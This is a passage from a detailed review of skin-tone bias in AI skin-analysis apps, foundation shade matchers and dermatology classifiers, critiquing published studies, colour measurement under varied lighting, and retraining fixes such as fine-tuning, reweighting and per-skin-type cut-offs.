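Draelos, Kesty and Kesty (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Predicts Fitzpatrick Skin Type, Pigmentation, Redness, and Wrinkle Severity*, built a model for staff without dermatology training who plan laser treatments. Misjudging a patient's skin in this work can lead to burns and lasting discolouration. They collected 3,662 face photographs from the web, and one dermatologist labelled them all on five scales. The model's average accuracy was 85.4%, calculated by treating each level of each scale as a separate yes-or-no question. This method inflates accuracy for rare levels. Only about 100 photographs showed the most severe redness, so a model that always answered "no" to that level would be right about 97% of the time. The average AUROC, which isn't inflated by rare levels, was 0.83, but for slight redness it was 0.61, not far above guessing. These results pool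 faces of every skin tone, so they don't show whether the model grades redness or wrinkles as well on dark skin as on light skin. Two of the three affiliations on the paper are AI companies.

The largest study of brown skin did not compare the software with a dermatologist. Arora, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Skin Parameter Assessment in Indian Adults*, analysed 20,914 face scans from SkinSensAI, an Indian app, to establish what scores are normal for Indian adults. The app scores 12 features from 1 to 5. Two of them, dehydration and texture, correlated perfectly, which suggests that they are the same measurement under two names. The paper also reports that about 30% of people scored 4 or more on at least one feature. That can't be right, because the median score for dark circles was 4, so at least half scored 4 or more on that feature alone. At least one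 author is affiliated with the app's maker, Ningen Skin Sciences.

Company researchers wrote or led most of the studies of these tools. Every author of the South African study worked for L'Oréal or ModiFace, and L'Oréal's researchers led both American studies. Estée Lauder employees developed a facial age score in *Development of a novel facial age assessment model* (2025). The vendor chooses which tool to test, on whom and by what measure, and outsiders don't see the tests it doesn't publish. A link to the vendor doesn't make a result wrong, and L'Oréal did publish its weak pigmentation scores.

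A wider review suggests that the problem isn't confined to these companies. Aguglia, Niederegger and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Aesthetic Practice*, found 55 studies of AI, augmented reality and robotics in cosmetic procedures, 33 of them using AI to analyse images. The average quality score was 4.9 out of 9, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, partly because few technologies had been through a test on outside data. (One of the reviewers, Diala Haykal, also co-wrote L'Oréal's 2026 study.)

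Independent tests on dark skin are harder to find. For NewBeauty's *AI tools for skin care*, a Black beauty writer tried several brands' tools on her own face. Vichy's tool flagged pigmentation, while L'Oréal's SkinGenius left out both pigmentation and the dark marks that remain after inflammation. Most of the tools missed the concerns that mattered most to her. Her test is anecdotal, but the difference between the Vichy and SkinGenius results is notable because L'Oréal owns Vichy.

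### What counts as good skin

In 2016 the company Youth Laboratories ran Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest judged by software. About 6,000 people from more than 100 countries sent in photographs. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, a few were Asian and one had dark skin. Most of the entrants were white too, so some imbalance was likely, but large groups had entered from India and Africa. The organisers blamed training data with too few people of colour. That may well have been part of the cause, but one of the judging programs scored pimples and pigmentation, and more training pictures would not change a rule that counted pigmentation as a fault.

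Companies now describe their software in more neutral terms. In Personal Care Insights' *Outsmarting AI beauty bias*, the skin analysis company Haut.AI puts "skin concerns" ahead of beauty standards, and its rival EveLab Insight describes its measurements as objective and related to health. These descriptions are fair for acne, but much less clearly so for pores, which are the normal openings of hair follicles and glands. Large pores are a common cosmetic complaint, and software scores them as worse for that reason.

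In L'Oréal's 2026 study, 253 people in New York guessed the age of each woman photographed. Wrinkles and sagging went with higher guesses, but pores, dark spots and redness were so weakly related to the guesses that the team left all three out of its age formula. This is a reason to doubt that those three signs make people look older. The company's software also agreed least with dermatologists when scoring pores and dark spots.

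Wrinkles increase with age, but they first appear at different ages in different populations. The South African paper gives the average age at which visible wrinkles appear as 33 for European women, 39 for East Asian women, 40 for Indian women and 52 for women of African descent. First visible wrinkles at 45 are therefore late for a European woman but early for a woman of African descent. Software that compares a 45-year-old Black customer with all women her age could reassure her even if her skin has aged faster than is usual for her group.

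Those four ages come from L'Oréal's four atlases, so comparing them assumes that the first visible grade is equivalent in every atlas. Estée Lauder's researchers avoided this problem by scoring women of four ethnic groups on a single 0 to 10 scale. This makes the groups comparable, but only for signs that mean the same thing on every skin. Some common scales include signs that don't. The wrinkle scale that Draelos and colleagues used lists "yellow-gray skin color" and prominent brown pigmentation among its signs of advanced ageing, so a grader has to judge skin colour to grade wrinkles.

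Software can score pigmentation too low or too high on darker skin. *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades* (2026) grades cheek spots by their number, size and contrast with the surrounding skin. The same spot would therefore score lower on darker skin, and a customer who wanted help with it might be told she had no problem. The Indian app seems to score darker skin too high. People with darker Fitzpatrick types had higher scores for spots and dark circles, although all of them reported good health. The app also assigned skin types from the same photographs, so a dim picture could have raised both the skin type and the pigmentation score.

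Arora and colleagues suggest that dark circles in Indian adults are largely constitutional or genetic, because they appear at every age. They still score the circles by "severity", with a median of 4 out of 5, and propose percentiles so that doctors can compare patients with other Indians. Percentiles would help a doctor see that a 4 is ordinary, but not an app user who sees only the raw score.

Georgievskaya, Tlyachev and Danko (2023), in *How artificial intelligence adopts human biases*, list the stages at which bias can enter cosmetic software, starting with the choice of what to measure. As with classifiers, comparing the software with experts can't detect a mistake that the experts share. If dermatologists also gave the typical Indian adult a 4 for dark circles, the software would pass the comparison even though at least half of its healthy users scored near the top of the severity scale.

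## Experiments on matching foundation to skin

A foundation match is easier to check than a pore score because an instrument can measure the colour of both skin and product. But most published experiments test only one part of the matching process, and few report results by skin tone.

Most shade matchers that work from a photograph follow roughly the same steps:

1. The customer takes a selfie.
2. The program checks the lighting, or corrects the colours using a card of known colours in the picture.
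3. It finds the pixels that show skin and ignores hair, eyes and background.
4. It averages those pixels to estimate the skin colour, often as L*, a* and b*.
5. It calculates the colour difference between that estimate and every shade in the range.
6. It lists the shades, closest first.

Step 5 usually relies on the CIEDE2000 formula, which uses the same CIELAB coordinates as the simple distance used earlier but shrinks some differences to match what people see. It divides a difference in lightness by 1 + 0.015(L − 50)²/√(20 + (L − 50)²), where L is the average lightness of the two colours. A gap of 5 lightness units counts as 5 for medium skin with an L* of 50, but only 3.7 for very dark skin with an L* of 25. *Improving the Accuracy of Beauty Product Recommendations by Assessing Face Illumination Quality* (Afshar, Yeon and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for the result: colours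 are very close below 2, similar from 2 to 5, and start to look quite different above 10.

### Measurements of real skin

To build or test a foundation matcher, engineers need to know what colours skin comes in. *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)* (Lu, Xiao et al., 2025) provides 15,256 measurements that laboratories in eight countries took from 2,113 people between 2012 and 2024 under a shared protocol. The instrument touches the skin, blocks out room light and records how much light the skin reflects at each wavelength. Engineers can use this spectrum to calculate the skin's colour in any light. A single colour value is less useful because a foundation that matches the skin under a shop's lamps can look wrong in daylight.

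The Archive has little data on dark skin. Only 147 participants (7%) were African, and the team measured all of them in the United Kingdom. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measurements of Africans living in Africa or of people of mixed ethnicity. They also excluded participants whose readings differed by more than 15 units between body sites. This rule could exclude people with dark skin more often, because their palms are often much lighter than the backs of their hands. In October 2026 the University of Leeds reported in *Making skin colour research more inclusive* that the team was working to collect measurements in Tanzania.

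Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, analysed most of the Archive by ethnic group. Average lightness was 63.5 for Japanese participants, 61.2 for Caucasian, 52.7 for South Asian and 39.6 for African. But people within a group varied so much that typically 89% of one group's measurements had a visually indistinguishable match in another group. A matcher that asked for ethnicity instead of measuring skin would therefore often be wrong. Yellowness varied most in the African group, with a standard deviation of 4.3 compared with 2.3 to 2.7 in the others, so a brand that adds several dark shades of the same hue will probably still miss many customers.

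### Light, exposure and glare

The light a camera records from skin is the light falling on the face multiplied by the share the skin reflects. Skin that reflects 10% of 100 units of light sends back 10 units, and so does skin that reflects 40% of 25 units. A program given only a tightly cropped face can't tell dark skin in bright light from lighter skin in dim light, so it relies on what was common in its training data.

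Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, measured how this ambiguity affects programs that build 3D avatars, which also have to estimate skin colour from a photograph. They placed scans of 206 heads in computer-generated scenes, producing 2,163 faces whose skin colour was known. The table gives the average error, in degrees of the individual typology angle, for six skin tone groups from the lightest (I) to the darkest (VI).

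| Method | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECA | 9 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 39 | 84 |
| GANFIT | 95 | 88 | 76 | 65 | 38 | 12 |
| Feng's method, standard face model | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 46 |
| Feng's method, balanced face model | 12 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

DECA, an existing method, did far worse on the darkest skin than on any other. Another, GANFIT, had the opposite problem, which Feng's team attributes to training pictures taken in lower light. Their own method estimates the lighting from the whole scene. It still had an error of 46 degrees on the darkest skin when combined with a standard face model built from 200 white people. Replacing that model with one built from 54 heads of all skin tones reduced the error to 18 degrees, but roughly doubled it for groups II and III. The faces and scenes were computer-generated, so errors in ordinary selfies may differ.

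A phone's exposure setting also changes the skin-tone estimate. Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, photographed the fingers of four volunteers with an iPhone 11 and compared the results with a colorimeter. Skin appeared lighter at higher exposures. With the flash and room lights off, one exposure setting came closest to the colorimeter for all four people. Four people are too few to show that this setting suits everyone, and a customer at home will usually let the phone choose the exposure.

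Glare distorts lightness estimates more on dark skin. Skin with an L* of 39.6, the African average in the Archive, reflects about 11% of the light, and skin with an L* of 61.2, the Caucasian average, reflects about 29.5%. If an oily forehead adds 4 percentage points of white shine to each, the estimated lightness rises by 6 units for the darker skin and by 3.3 for the lighter, so the same shine shifts the darker customer's match further towards a foundation that is too pale. Software can reduce this error by discarding shiny pixels. *Consistent Image-Based Measurement and Classification of Skin Color*, an early Hewlett-Packard paper by Harville, Baker and colleagues, describes a skin colour estimate designed to resist shine, shadows and blemishes.

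### Checking the light first

Afshar and colleagues at Amazon instead tried rejecting badly lit photographs. Their program tells customers whether the light on their face is good enough. To train it, they recoloured 1,000 faces to two light and two dark skin tones and applied 200 lighting patterns to each recoloured face, giving 800,000 pictures. They tested it on 674 real photographs, alongside an earlier program and a version of their own whose lighting patterns came from a single light-skinned person.

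| | Well-lit photographs accepted | Badly lit photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's program | 86.5% | 72% |
| Version based on a light-skinned person | 60% | 78.9% |
| Earlier program | 18.1% | 100% |

Afshar and colleagues report that the two weaker programs rejected most photographs of dark skin, whatever the light. A customer with dark skin would repeatedly be told to find better light, even when the light was good. They also report that their own program works on all skin tones, but they did not publish the skin tones in the test set or separate results for each, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

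Even with a good lighting check, skin colour estimates still contain a lot of error. The team also generated six faces spread over the Monk scale, lit them in many ways, and compared each estimated skin colour with the estimate from the best-lit picture of the same face. In badly lit pictures, the average difference for each face was between 9 and 18 units. In well-lit pictures, it was 4 units for one face and 7 to 8 for the other five, above the 5-unit limit for similar colours.

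### The Purdue and MIME study

Mao, Merkle and Allebach (2022), in *A Color Image Analysis Tool to Help Users Choose a Makeup Foundation Color*, tried to predict how skin would look with a given foundation on it. The team came from Purdue University and MIME, a company that funded the work. Each participant took a selfie with bare skin, under diffuse lamps and beside a colour card. They then chose three or four shades close to their own skin colour, applied them one at a time, and took another selfie after each had dried.

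The team ended up with 63 pairs of pictures. The paper reports 19 participants, but its skin tone table adds up to 18: four fair, four light, four medium, three tan and three dark. Only 10 of the 63 pairs came from the dark group.

A simple linear formula predicted the colour of made-up skin from the L*, a* and b* values of the bare skin and the foundation, with an average error of about 0.9 units. However, the test was easy because the team left out only one skin-foundation pair at a time, so the formula had usually been fitted to data from the same person in other shades. Everyone also wore shades near their own skin colour, so predicting no change from the bare skin might have done fairly well. The paper doesn't report that comparison, or the error for each skin tone.

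The colour correction is also probably less accurate than it looks. The team reported average errors of 0.75 for a light-skinned participant's picture and 0.91 for a dark-skinned participant's, but they calculated these errors on the same 35 colour patches they had used to fit the correction. The correction has three parts, with 11 adjustable numbers for each output. A formula that flexible will fit 35 points closely even if it is less accurate on skin. They also dropped five pictures with large errors, and the paper doesn't give the skin tones of the people in them.

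The study's method of finding skin could miss darker skin in photographs taken outside the laboratory. Among other conditions, a pixel counts as skin only if its red value is above 95 on a scale from 0 to 255. In a correctly exposed photograph, the average African skin colour in the Archive would have a red value of about 117, and the average Caucasian skin colour about 176. If the camera received half as much light, these values would fall to about 84 and 128, and the program would no longer count the darker colour as skin. It might then average only the brightest parts of the face, including the shine, and recommend a shade that is too light.

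### When equal errors give unequal matches

Even if a program measured every skin tone equally well, customers would not get equally good matches, because the shades on sale are not evenly spaced. Suppose a foundation has light shades every 2 units of lightness (L*) but only two dark shades, at L* 28 and 40. For simplicity, the skins and shades differ only in lightness, and the colour difference is the difference in L*. The program reads two customers' skin as 2 units too light.

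| | Lighter customer | Darker customer |
|---|---|---|
| True lightness of the skin | 65 | 33 |
| Lightness the program estimates | 67 | 35 |
| Nearby shades | 63, 65, 67, 69 | 28, 40 |
| Shade the program recommends | 67 | 40 |
| Difference from the true skin | 2 | 7 |
| Difference for the best shade available | 0 | 5 |

How bad these differences look depends on the skin. Lu and colleagues (2026) cite experiments with artificial skin for facial prostheses, in which half of observers accepted a colour difference of up to 3.0 on lighter skin and up to 4.4 on darker skin. By that standard, only the lighter customer's match is acceptable. Even a perfect camera would not have given the darker customer an acceptable match, because the best shade available is still 5 units away.

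For both customers, the software recommends a shade 2 units worse than the best one available. The other 5 units of the darker customer's mismatch come from the range. An audit that only compared the software's skin readings with a colorimeter's would find no gap, and an audit that only measured the final match would blame the software for shades missing from the range. Auditors need to measure both the recommended shade and the best available one.

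Real foundation ranges are uneven too. For each of six generated faces, Afshar and colleagues counted the shades in a 39-shade range that were within 5 units of the estimated skin colour. In well-lit pictures, one face had 13 close matches and another had one. Bad lighting made the matches unreliable. One light-to-medium face had no close match in a range of 12 deep shades, but in badly lit pictures 11 of the 12 appeared to be close matches.

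### The shades on sale

The singer Rihanna launched Fenty Beauty in 2017 with 40 foundation shades, and a rival, Make Up For Ever, replied that it had offered 40 since 2015. The Pudding's *Beauty Brawl* (2018) compared the two ranges by measuring the lightness of every shade shown on the brands' websites. Of Make Up For Ever's 40 shades, 31 had a lightness between 60 and 90, while Fenty's were spread more evenly and included more of the lightest and darkest shades.

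Several American bestsellers covered dark shades as well as Fenty did, and Maybelline and L'Oréal had shades in the 10 to 20 range, where Fenty had none. Nigerian brands offered mostly dark shades but no more than 11 shades each. Japanese bestsellers had no shades darker than the 50 to 60 range, and Indian bestsellers had only one in total. This similarity is striking because the South Asian participants in the Archive, who were mainly Pakistani, had skin about 11 units darker on average than the Japanese participants.

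The website colours are better for comparing brands than for predicting who will find a match. The lightest skin Cook's team measured had a lightness of around 70, so a website swatch at 85 is probably brighter than the product. The Pudding also notes that it didn't account for undertone or how a foundation changes once applied. Undertone matters even for people with fairly light skin. In *Rihanna's 'Fenty effect' could teach AI developers about inclusivity and fighting bias*, Xiang (2024) recalls that foundations too light and pink for her yellow undertone left her looking ashen. She leads AI ethics at Sony, where Thong's team developed the hue measure described earlier.

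Dark shades can also be harder to make. *Color Corrected Perfectly Tuning to Black Skin Tones*, in Cosmetics & Toiletries, describes an experiment in which white, yellow, red and black pigments produced a range of skin colours, but the darker ones also needed violet and green. Even when a shade exists, shops may not stock it. In BeautyMatter's *The AI Foundation Wars Start With The Camera* (2026), the founder of BoldHue, which sells a machine for mixing foundation at home, said that most brands offer about 50 shades but shops stock only about 20 of them.

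CosmeticOBS's *In search of the right shade* (2026) reports a survey of more than 4,300 American women, in which 39%, and 61% of those with darker skin, had stopped using a brand because its shade range was too narrow.

### The closest shade and the preferred shade

Some people don't want the foundation shade closest to their skin, and Afshar and colleagues note that they may prefer one that is lighter, darker, warmer or cooler. According to BeautyMatter, white customers in Britain may want a slightly bronze foundation, while French customers tend to prefer a paler one.

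In a trial of tinted sunscreens, smaller changes in skin colour did not mean greater satisfaction. For *Color Evaluation of Tinted Sunscreens on Diverse Skin Tones* (2026), Dumbuya, Yamamoto and colleagues recruited 40 people, ten each of Fitzpatrick types III to VI. Each person chose two products, which a technician applied to opposite sides of the face. The team measured how much each product changed the skin's bare colour. Most of L'Oréal's own shades caused large changes on types III and IV, but those participants were pleased, probably because the products evened out their skin. Participants with types V and VI were less satisfied, although most products changed their skin colour less.

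A "universal" tint made one participant's skin less red by 2.3 units and less yellow by 4.0, and that person rated the colour match poorly. A different product made another participant's skin less red by 2.4 units and less yellow by 4.2, and that person was highly satisfied. The two had different skin types and the products differed in other ways, but a program that scored only the shift in redness and yellowness would have rated the two products almost the same.

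None of the 20 people with skin types V and VI chose the universal tint. The team calls this a unanimous rejection, which slightly overstates the result, since each person in that part of the trial could pick only one of three tinted sunscreens. The trial was also small, with a single dermatologist as judge. L'Oréal employed three of its seven authors and sells the brand that supplied four of the seven products.

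In August 2026 Estée Lauder and the University of Leeds announced experiments on how people perceive undertones and how large a colour difference must be for them to notice it, particularly in everyday viewing conditions (Estée Lauder, 2026). The researchers, led by Kaida Xiao, one of the Archive's creators, will compare these judgements with instrument readings. If they recruit enough people with dark skin, the results could be used to replace a single cut-off of 2 or 5 units with limits that depend on skin tone and on the direction of the colour difference. The partners have not yet published results, and their announcement does not include the number of participants or their skin tones.

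The shade a matcher should recommend depends on what the customer wants as well as on which color differences people can see. If a company trains its software on past purchases in a market where people often buy foundation lighter than their skin, the software will learn to recommend lighter shades to everyone, including customers who want an exact match. A matcher could avoid this by finding the closest shade first and then asking whether the customer wants one that is lighter, darker, warmer or cooler.

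### Matchers on sale

No known independent test reports the accuracy of a commercial shade matcher by skin tone. The published figures come mainly from the companies that make or use the tools, and many measure sales rather than whether the shades matched. According to BeautyMatter, a supplier credits its matcher with tripling the conversion rate at e.l.f. Beauty compared with other online shopping tools, and FitSkin, which makes a scanner for shops, reports that the average basket at Sephora doubles when staff use it.

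Clarins, a French cosmetics company, reports that its in-store tool agrees with a professional make-up artist 96% of the time. But if a tenth of the customers tested had dark skin, the tool could have reached 96% by agreeing with the artist on only 60% of those customers and on all of the others. The artist may also have chosen shades partly to flatter the customer, not just to match their skin.

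The companies disagree about whether a phone camera can do the job. Perfect Corp. relies on its software to process the camera's signal. FitSkin's chief executive says that iPhones and other cameras don't capture dark skin accurately, though he sells a hardware attachment meant to solve the problem. IlluminateAI, whose technology Clarins and e.l.f. use, takes a series of selfies while changing the light from the phone's screen, then subtracts the light of the room. This is a sensible way to address the ambiguity that Feng's team described, because the program controls one of the light sources. But dark skin reflects less of the screen's light (a little over a third as much as light skin, using the Archive's averages for African and Caucasian skin), so errors in the camera's signal will affect the program's estimate more. Testing the program across skin tones would show whether this matters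 in practice.

Research on classifying skin tone doesn't show how well a tool can match foundation to skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* describes skin tone classification as unsolved for everyday photographs. Personal Care Insights' *Study highlights AI-powered system for skin tone classification* reports that a new tool called AIDA classified 97% of skin tones correctly, compared with 87% for a neural network, and suggests that it could improve shade matching. However, two people in the same skin tone group may need different foundations, so accurate classification doesn't establish that a tool can choose between neighbouring shades.

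An independent test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could recruit equal numbers of people from each part of the Monk scale, measure their skin with a colorimeter, and have them use several matchers on their own phones at home. They would then measure how far each recommended shade was from the person's skin and from the closest shade in the range, and ask participants whether they preferred the recommended shade or the closest one, without telling them which was which.

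## What retraining and other technical fixes achieve

Outside researchers can download and retrain many dermatology classifiers, but rarely a cosmetics company's pore scorer or shade matcher, so most published attempts to close a skin tone gap concern diagnosis. Each attempt also gives some evidence about the cause of the gap. If adding pictures of dark skin closes it, a shortage of such pictures was probably part of the cause. If lowering the cut-off closes it, the network already ranked the cases well but scored them too low.

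### Fine-tuning on more varied images

After testing three classifiers on DDI, Daneshjou and colleagues tried to improve the two whose weights they could adjust, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model. They split the 656 photographs at random into 60% for training, 20% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for the final test, with the same mix of skin types and of benign and malignant lesions in each part. Because a large network can easily memorise about 390 training pictures, they rotated, cropped, blurred and recoloured the pictures and blended pairs into new ones. They repeated the procedure 20 times with different splits and averaged the results.

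They also tried to repair DeepDerm without new images, using three existing training methods designed to make networks treat groups alike. GroupDRO focuses training on whichever group has the highest error. CORAL penalises the network for representing the groups differently. CDANN trains a second network to predict which group a picture came from, and trains the first to make those predictions fail.

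| AUROC on DDI | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm, original | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm with GroupDRO | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm with CORAL | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepDerm with CDANN | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| DeepDerm, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model, original | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HAM10000 model, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning closed the gap in both networks, mostly by improving results on dark skin. The HAM10000 model gained 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light skin. It had trained only on dermoscopy images, so if the switch to ordinary photographs had been its main problem, fine-tuning on them should have helped with light skin too. However, it had less room to improve on light skin, where the dermatologists scored only 0.75.

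It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning on DDI taught the networks to read images of dark skin or to recognize new diseases. Two thirds of the cancers on the darkest skin in DDI are uncommon kinds that the original networks had rarely or never seen, so the fine-tuning images combined dark skin with unfamiliar diseases. Repeating the fine-tuning with only the light-skinned images, or only the common diseases, would help separate the two effects.

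The test was also small, and its pictures closely resembled the training pictures. Each split left about ten cancers on the darkest skin for testing, and all 20 splits drew on the same 48. The published confidence interval for DeepDerm on dark skin, 0.69 to 0.80, therefore understates how much the result could change with new patients. Every picture came from Stanford's clinics, and most were taken with a clinic phone about six inches from the lesion. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the collection, which had 440 images of 390 people. The team does not report keeping each patient's pictures on one side of the split. A network could do well on such a test partly by recognising how the clinic takes pictures, or even the patient. The reported results are also AUROCs, which don't show whether the fine-tuned networks would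 still miss more cancers on dark skin at a single cut-off.

The three methods that used no new images left the gap as wide as before. Daneshjou's team attributes this to the lack of diverse images. The 2021 paper adds that DeepDerm had trained on some images from Stanford, which makes it less likely that an unfamiliar clinic explains the gap. The team's conclusion is plausible, but this was a weak test of the methods. DeepDerm's training images had no skin type labels, so the team grouped them by their five sources instead and divided each group into benign and malignant. If all five sources contain mostly light skin, a network that treats them alike has learned little about dark skin.

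There is less evidence for chatbots. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology*, Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SkinGPT-4, which describes skin pictures in sentences, on 600 cases from SCIN chosen to balance the six skin types. They left the part that reads images unchanged and trained a new final stage that picks one of six diseases. Their abstract gives an average fairness score of 0.75 and a largest gap between skin tones of 0.21, while their results section gives 0.53 and 0.50. Because it is unclear whether these figures describe the same model, they can't show whether the fix worked.

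### A separate model for each skin tone group

Shah and colleagues tested whether a classifier does better if it trains only on images of people with similar skin tones. They pooled selected lesions from DDI and Fitzpatrick17k, including 216 images of skin types V and VI. For testing, they set aside 50 images from each skin tone group, half of them malignant. That left 166 for the darkest group, so they used 165 images to develop every model to keep the comparison fair, with a fifth of those for choosing settings. They ran each experiment 20 times.

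| AUROC, by training images | Tested on I–II | Tested on III–IV | Tested on V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of the three groups | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Types I–II only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Types III–IV only | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Types V–VI only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Types I–IV merged | 0.84 | 0.86 | – |

The model trained on equal numbers of pictures of each skin tone did best on the darkest skin and worst on the lightest, the reverse of the usual pattern, with a gap of 0.10. Pham and colleagues say that equal numbers do not guarantee equal performance, because diseases, image types and how doctors confirm a diagnosis also matter.

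One possible reason is that the pictures of dark skin contained a shortcut. The team needed about as many malignant lesions as benign ones, or roughly 108 of each on dark skin. DDI has only 16 common cancers on the darkest skin. If the team used no other cancers from DDI, about 92 of the 135 Fitzpatrick17k pictures of dark skin were malignant, while 65 of the 81 DDI pictures were benign. A network that only recognised which collection a picture came from, perhaps by its framing, would then be right nearly three quarters of the time. The shortcut would help far less on light skin, where fewer than one in eight of the available pictures came from DDI. Another possible reason is chance. With 25 malignant and 25 benign lesions per group, two equally good results would differ by 0.10 or more on about one test set in six. Repeating the experiment helps only partly, because there are so few pictures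 of dark skin.

Training a separate model for each group cut the gap from 0.10 to 0.06. The lightest group's score rose from 0.83 to 0.87 and no other group's score fell, so the gap narrowed without levelling down, in which the better-served group gets worse. The darkest group stayed at 0.93. Each separate model trained on 165 images of its group, while the mixed model had only about 55 of each, so the improvement may come from having more relevant images rather than from specialising.

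When Shah's team trained one model on types I to IV, AUROC on types I and II fell from 0.87 to 0.84, which they take as evidence against coarse skin tone categories. But the merged model had only about half as many images of each type, which may explain the drop, and its scores were almost the same as the mixed model's. The experiment also didn't test training one model on all 2,110 images, which a developer could do instead of discarding most of the light-skinned ones.

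With separate models, someone also has to decide which model each patient gets. If a clinic used the model for types V and VI on light-skinned patients, the expected AUROC would be 0.79 instead of 0.87. Errors that large should be rare, but annotators often disagree by one type, which can put a patient in the neighbouring group.

### Giving rare skin colours more weight

Developers can weight some pictures more heavily during training, so that mistakes on them change the network more. They usually set the weights by group, which requires a boundary between groups and treats everyone inside a group alike. A team at the University of Hull has tried weighting each picture by the skin colour it shows instead.

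In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), the program calculates an individual typology angle for every pixel of healthy skin around the lesion and measures how far the distribution of angles is from a reference distribution. The team uses a separate set of pictures to estimate how often the network is right at each distance, with one curve for benign lesions and another for malignant ones. Each picture's weight in training is 1 minus that estimate. If the network is right for 90% of lesions with one skin colour and 60% with another, the pictures get weights of 0.1 and 0.4, so a mistake on the second group counts four times as much.

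The team trained four kinds of network on HAM10000 and on BCN20000, the Barcelona set. Before any fixes, the average gap in sensitivity between the best and worst groups was 20.9 percentage points when they divided the patients into three skin tone groups and 28.6 points when they used six. The increase does suggest, as the team says, that broad groups hide differences, but part of it is arithmetic. Splitting a group in two can widen the gap between best and worst but never narrow it, because one part will score at or above the old average and the other at or below it. Chance variation in small groups widens the gap further.

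Individual weights mostly narrowed the gaps or left them unchanged, and accuracy stayed close to the original. Group weights were less stable, and with six groups they widened the sensitivity gap in two of the four networks. Individual weights did not reliably help a third network, MobileNetV2.

A second paper from the same university, *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), bases the weight on how rare a skin colour is:

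weight = 1 − (density − lowest density) / (highest density − lowest density)

Density here means how common pictures with similar skin are in the training set. The rarest skin colour gets a weight of 1 and the most common gets 0, so the network learns nothing from its mistakes on pictures of the most common colour. The team tested eleven measures of skin colour difference on three networks. They judged the results by the correlation between the number of training pictures of a skin colour and the network's accuracy on it, which should be near zero if the network does as well on rare colours as on common ones.

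In their table, this correlation moved closer to zero in 14 of the 33 combinations of network and measure, further away in 18, and stayed the same in one, which doesn't support their conclusion that the method consistently reduced it. Fidelity similarity, the measure they recommend, is the only one for which the correlation moved closer to zero in all three networks, and in MobileNetV2 it moved only from −0.152 to −0.150. Picking the best of eleven measures on the same test pictures also overstates how well it would do on new ones.

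HAM10000 has almost no images of dark skin to reweight. Of the 1,980 images in the results by skin type, 1,585 were of the lightest type and four were of the darkest. With conventional group weights, one network went from one correct answer to three on those four images, and another went from two to one.

Some of the "rare skin colours" may not be skin colours. One network's accuracy fell by about 20% as the angle rose from 60 to 120 degrees. Light skin can have an angle above 90 degrees only if b* is negative, meaning the pixels are bluish. Healthy skin is yellowish, so these pictures probably have a colour cast from the camera or from later editing (HAM10000's makers adjusted the brightness and hue of its images). Adding more pictures of any group of patients would therefore not necessarily fix the fall in accuracy.

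### A different cut-off for each skin type

Patients with psoriasis, a scaly inflammatory disease, may qualify for stronger drugs only if the rash covers enough of the body. Doctors estimate the area by counting the patient's palm as about 1% of the body's surface. Software can instead estimate the probability that each pixel in a photograph shows diseased skin, then mark the pixels above a cut-off. If the cut-off is too high for dark skin, the software marks too little of the rash, and the patient could lose access to the stronger drugs.

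Stothers and colleagues (2025), in *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, chose a separate cut-off for each Fitzpatrick type. They collected 754 psoriasis pictures of 631 people from six public sources and outlined each rash by hand. They trained three networks on 30% of the patients, tried cut-offs from 0.001 to 0.99 on another 30%, and tested the best ones on the remaining 40%. They scored the results with Dice, twice the overlap between the program's area and the true area, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the true rash covers 100 pixels and the program marks 60, of which 50 are right, Dice is 100/160, or about 0.63.

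| Dice score | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, one cut-off for everyone | 0.691 | 0.557 | 0.475 |
| U-Net, separate cut-offs | 0.657 | 0.563 | 0.590 |
| ResU-Net, one cut-off for everyone | 0.723 | 0.593 | 0.556 |
| ResU-Net, separate cut-offs | 0.730 | 0.561 | 0.656 |
| SETR-small, one cut-off for everyone | 0.597 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| SETR-small, separate cut-offs | 0.575 | 0.442 | 0.594 |

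All three networks improved on type VI, and in each the best cut-off for that type was much lower than for the other skin types. The networks had apparently detected much of the rash on the darkest skin but with less confidence, as one would expect where inflamed and healthy skin differ less in colour. Lowering the cut-off could therefore recover this part of the missed rash without new images.

The size of the gain is very uncertain because the whole collection has only 16 pictures of type VI skin. The team chose the cut-off on about five of them and tested it on about six. Types IV and V had far more pictures, but their results show that such a choice can still be unreliable. A separate cut-off always does at least as well as the shared one on the pictures used to choose it, but on the test pictures it did worse in four of the six comparisons for those two types, by up to 5%.

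Stothers and colleagues describe the method as virtually free because software can now label skin type with more than 95% accuracy. That seems optimistic, since a model that Gröger and colleagues trained to do this often got the type wrong, especially on unfamiliar images.

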